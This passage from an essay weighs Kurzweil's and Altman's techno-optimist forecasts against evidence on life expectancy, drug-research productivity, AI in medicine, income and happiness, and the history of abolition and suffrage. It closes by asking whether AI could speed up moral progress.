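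De Grey objects that past data can't show breakthroughs to be "implausible", the word Olshansky's team used in their title. He is right, and the team partly agree. They say their limits could be exceeded, and Medical Brief quotes their hope that a "second longevity revolution" will come from slowing ageing itself. Curing diseases one at a time would not be enough. By common estimates, eliminating cancer would add only about three years to life expectancy, because most of the survivors would soon die of something else.

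Forecasters have underestimated gains in life expectancy before. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* notes that many experts in the 1960s thought the gains were nearly over, just before better treatment and prevention of heart disease brought another large improvement. But *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* finds that even if future improvements in death rates were twice as large as expected, life expectancy would rise by 0.32 years per year of birth for people born between 1939 and 2000, compared with 0.46 for those born between 1900 and 1938. Meeting Kurzweil's date would require a much bigger medical advance than the one against heart disease.

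Some of the slowdown has social causes that better drugs alone won't remove. *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* found that gains slowed after 2011 in every country it covered except Norway, while body weight rose and diets stayed poor. Income matters too. American men in the top 1 per cent of earners live almost 15 years longer than those in the bottom 1 per cent. Some of that gap exists because illness makes people poor, but we already know how to prevent much of it.

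### Eroom's law and AI in medicine

Drug research is the field where Kurzweil most needs computing to help, but its productivity fell for sixty years. In 2012, Jack Scannell and his colleagues found that the number of new drugs per research dollar had halved about every nine years since 1950. They named this decline, which Thorstad uses as an example, Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). Over part of the same period, new methods let each chemist make perhaps 800 times as many molecules a year, and DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster.

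Scannell's team suggested several causes. A new drug has to improve on all the older ones, which are often good and cheap. Regulators demand more evidence after each disaster and rarely relax the rules later. Companies also replaced tests on living animals with screening of huge numbers of molecules against a single protein, which is faster but may be worse at predicting what happens in a patient.

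That last cause explains how research can get faster and less productive at the same time. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If a company finds candidates twice as fast but nine in ten still fail, it needs as many expensive trials for each success as before. Raising the success rate to two in ten would halve that number. The decline ended around 2010, partly because genetics helped companies choose better targets, and partly because they moved into rare diseases and cancers, where trials can be smaller.

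AI has improved the early steps of drug development. DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, whereas scientists had worked out about 170,000 by experiment. A 2024 review by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules had passed the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the usual rate. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about normal. The samples are small, but the results suggest that AI has become better at designing safe molecules than at choosing ones that work.

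Kurzweil's favourite example has the same weakness. Goodreads' *The Singularity Is Nearer Quotes* reproduces his account of how Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in two days with the help of machine learning and gave a volunteer the first dose 63 days later. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December 2020, eleven months after the design. Designing it instantly would have saved only two days. Eleven months was still extraordinarily fast, mainly because governments paid for factories before trial results were in and companies overlapped the stages of testing.

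Kurzweil expects simulated "digital trials" to replace human ones. Accurate simulations would remove the bottleneck, but researchers can establish their accuracy only by comparing them with results in real patients, which could take decades for ageing.

Other uses of AI help patients sooner. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 29 per cent more breast cancers and had 44 per cent fewer scans to read. In Kenya, researchers from OpenAI and the clinic chain Penda Health studied nearly 40,000 visits and found that clinicians with an AI assistant made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors.

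Altman's five-year forecast about medical advice came true, since millions of people now ask chatbots about their health. Whether the advice helps them is less certain. In an Oxford experiment with about 1,300 people, language models working alone named a relevant illness in about 95 per cent of test cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people who used their usual methods. They often left out important symptoms or missed the right suggestion. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but the experiment shows that people can fail to benefit from a model that performs well alone.

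### Income, technology and life satisfaction

People want to be happy as well as live longer. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin described what is now called the Easterlin paradox: richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, yet countries don't seem to become happier as they grow richer. Real income per person in the United States has more than doubled since 1972, when a national survey began asking Americans how happy they were, but reported happiness has not risen. Easterlin's explanation is that people get used to what they have and compare themselves with others, whose incomes are rising too.

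Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the Easterlin paradox in 2008 with data from many more countries. They found that people in richer countries are more satisfied. They also found that satisfaction tends to rise as a country's economy grows, though they accept that the United States is an exception. Some of the older evidence for the paradox came from Japan, where the survey's questions had changed over the years. Easterlin replied that Stevenson and Wolfers had mixed recoveries from recessions with long-run growth, and that the link between growth and satisfaction disappears over periods of ten years or more.

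Even if Stevenson and Wolfers are right that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, the effect would be hard to see as a country grows richer. Each doubling of income would add the same amount, about 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10, judging by comparisons between countries. At 2 per cent growth, income takes 35 years to double, and a recession or a change in the survey can easily hide a rise of that size.

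Their account is the more hopeful one, but it still conflicts with the title of Kurzweil's chapter. If income grows exponentially, satisfaction rises only linearly. A country that starts at 7 would reach 10, the top of the scale, after five doublings of income, when people are 32 times as rich. Life might keep improving in ways the survey can't measure, but we would need other evidence of that.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues in *The Sceptical Optimist* (2015) that we overestimate how much technology adds to well-being when we imagine losing it. Someone sent from 2026 to 1900 would badly miss antibiotics and the internet, but people in 1900 did not miss them. Agar attributes this to hedonic normalization, the process by which people form their goals in the world they grow up in. The first patients to receive a cure for cancer would be overjoyed, but their grandchildren would grow up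 expecting the cure and worry about something else.

Agar is persuasive about phones and faster cars but less so about pain and grief. Parents in 1800 knew that many children died, yet their letters show that they suffered when their own did. People also don't seem to adapt fully to wealth. More than a decade after winning, Swedes who had won larger lottery prizes were still more satisfied with their lives than those who had won less. Longer lives count as an improvement too, even if reported satisfaction stays flat. If people in two periods rate their lives at 7 out of 10, but those in the later period live for 80 years instead of 47, they have 33 more years at that level.

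### How slavery ended and women won the vote

Freedom and fair treatment depend on what people do to each other, and ending slavery, one of the greatest improvements in both, took generations. In May 1787 twelve men met in a London printing shop and founded a committee against the slave trade. They collected testimony from sailors, printed a diagram of captives packed into a ship, and organised petitions that had about 390,000 signatures by 1792. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law to end slavery in most of the empire. Enslaved people also forced change themselves, by winning a revolution in Haiti and rebelling in Jamaica in 1831. It took a civil war to end slavery in the United States, and Brazil did not abolish it until 1888.

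American women held their first convention on women's rights at Seneca Falls, New York, in 1848. The country gave women the vote in 1920, when only one of the women who had signed the convention's declaration was still alive. In both campaigns, people had to persuade others that a familiar practice was wrong, build organisations that outlived their founders, and turn their opinions into law.

Cheap printing helped abolitionists spread the diagram of the slave ship, and railways carried their speakers to meetings. But technology also strengthened slavery. The cotton gin, which Eli Whitney patented in 1794, made it much faster to separate cotton fibre from seed. Growing cotton became so profitable that planters wanted more slaves, and the number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to 4 million in 1860.

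Advanced technology was also not enough to secure voting rights for women. New Zealand, a farming colony, gave women the vote in 1893. Switzerland, one of the richest and most industrialized countries in the world, did not do so in national elections until 1971. The difference came from politics and institutions, since Swiss men had to approve the change in a referendum and had rejected it in 1959.

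Honigmann (2024), in *An AI visionary looks forward to the best of all possible worlds*, calls Kurzweil "a master of all sciences except politics". He expects each technology to create losers faster than it benefits society as a whole, and notes that Kurzweil dismisses the fear that rich elites would keep the new abundance for themselves. Altman takes this danger more seriously, since his essay proposes a tax on the largest companies. But those companies can lobby the legislature that has to pass the tax, and progress in computing doesn't make it easier to pass.

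### When saving time becomes the goal

Lewis Mumford, an American critic of technology, thought that machines could also change what people consider good. In Compact, Conor McGlynn applies Mumford's books to AI. Mumford argued that people once valued technology for serving human purposes, but had come to treat efficiency as a purpose in itself and to accept each new product just because it was new. McGlynn writes that saving time then counts as "a good in itself", whatever it does to the rest of life. He observes that people in technologically advanced societies have fewer close friends and weaker social ties, though he doesn't claim that technology clearly caused this.

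Research on household appliances gives Mumford some support. The sociologist Joann Vanek found that American housewives without paid jobs spent about 52 hours a week on housework in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s, although many had acquired washing machines and vacuum cleaners in between. Families washed their clothes more often and expected cleaner homes, which used up the time the machines saved.

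Saving time can still be valuable, despite Mumford's worry. A woman who no longer carries water for three hours a day can go to school, which almost anyone would call a gain. Whether an hour saved by an AI system is also a gain depends on how it is used and who decides. A nurse might spend longer with each patient, or her employer might assign her more patients.

### Whether AI could speed up moral progress

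Supporters can reasonably reply to the history of slavery and the vote that wealth and knowledge may not decide moral questions, but they make it easier for people to act on the answers. Slaveholders seem to have feared this effect of knowledge, since several southern states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read. Frederick Douglass learned anyway and became one of slavery's most effective opponents. The economist Benjamin Friedman argues that rising living standards also make people more tolerant, because people who are doing better than before worry less about others catching up.

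Prosperity is linked to tolerance and democracy, but only loosely. Planters who grew rich on cotton did not become more tolerant, and Friedman himself treats the American reforms of the 1930s as an exception, since they came during a depression. Democracy has also declined during the decades when computing spread fastest. The V-Dem Institute, which rates governments, estimated that 72 per cent of the world's people lived under autocracy in 2024, the highest share since 1978.

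AI could help people reason together. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2024 with more than 5,000 people in Britain, who discussed divisive political questions in small groups. A language model wrote statements meant to capture what each group agreed on. Participants preferred them to a human mediator's statements 56 per cent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. In the same year, Thomas Costello and colleagues found that a conversation with a language model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted at least two months.

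These results are encouraging, but agreement isn't necessarily moral progress, since many societies agreed for centuries that slavery was acceptable. A model that can talk people out of false beliefs can probably also persuade them of new ones. Better evidence would be that AI helps people notice an injustice they had overlooked, that they still reject it months later after hearing the best opposing arguments, and that the victims are freer or safer as a result.

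The speed of reform would provide a further test. The law that ended British colonial slavery came 46 years after the meeting in the printing shop. Researchers could measure how long comparable reforms take, from the first organised campaign to a law that officials enforce, in countries that adopt AI early and in similar countries that adopt it late. If the early adopters consistently needed years where the others needed decades, and the reforms lasted, that would be good evidence that AI speeds up moral progress. Faster lawmaking alone would not be enough evidence, because a government can also use AI to take rights away faster.
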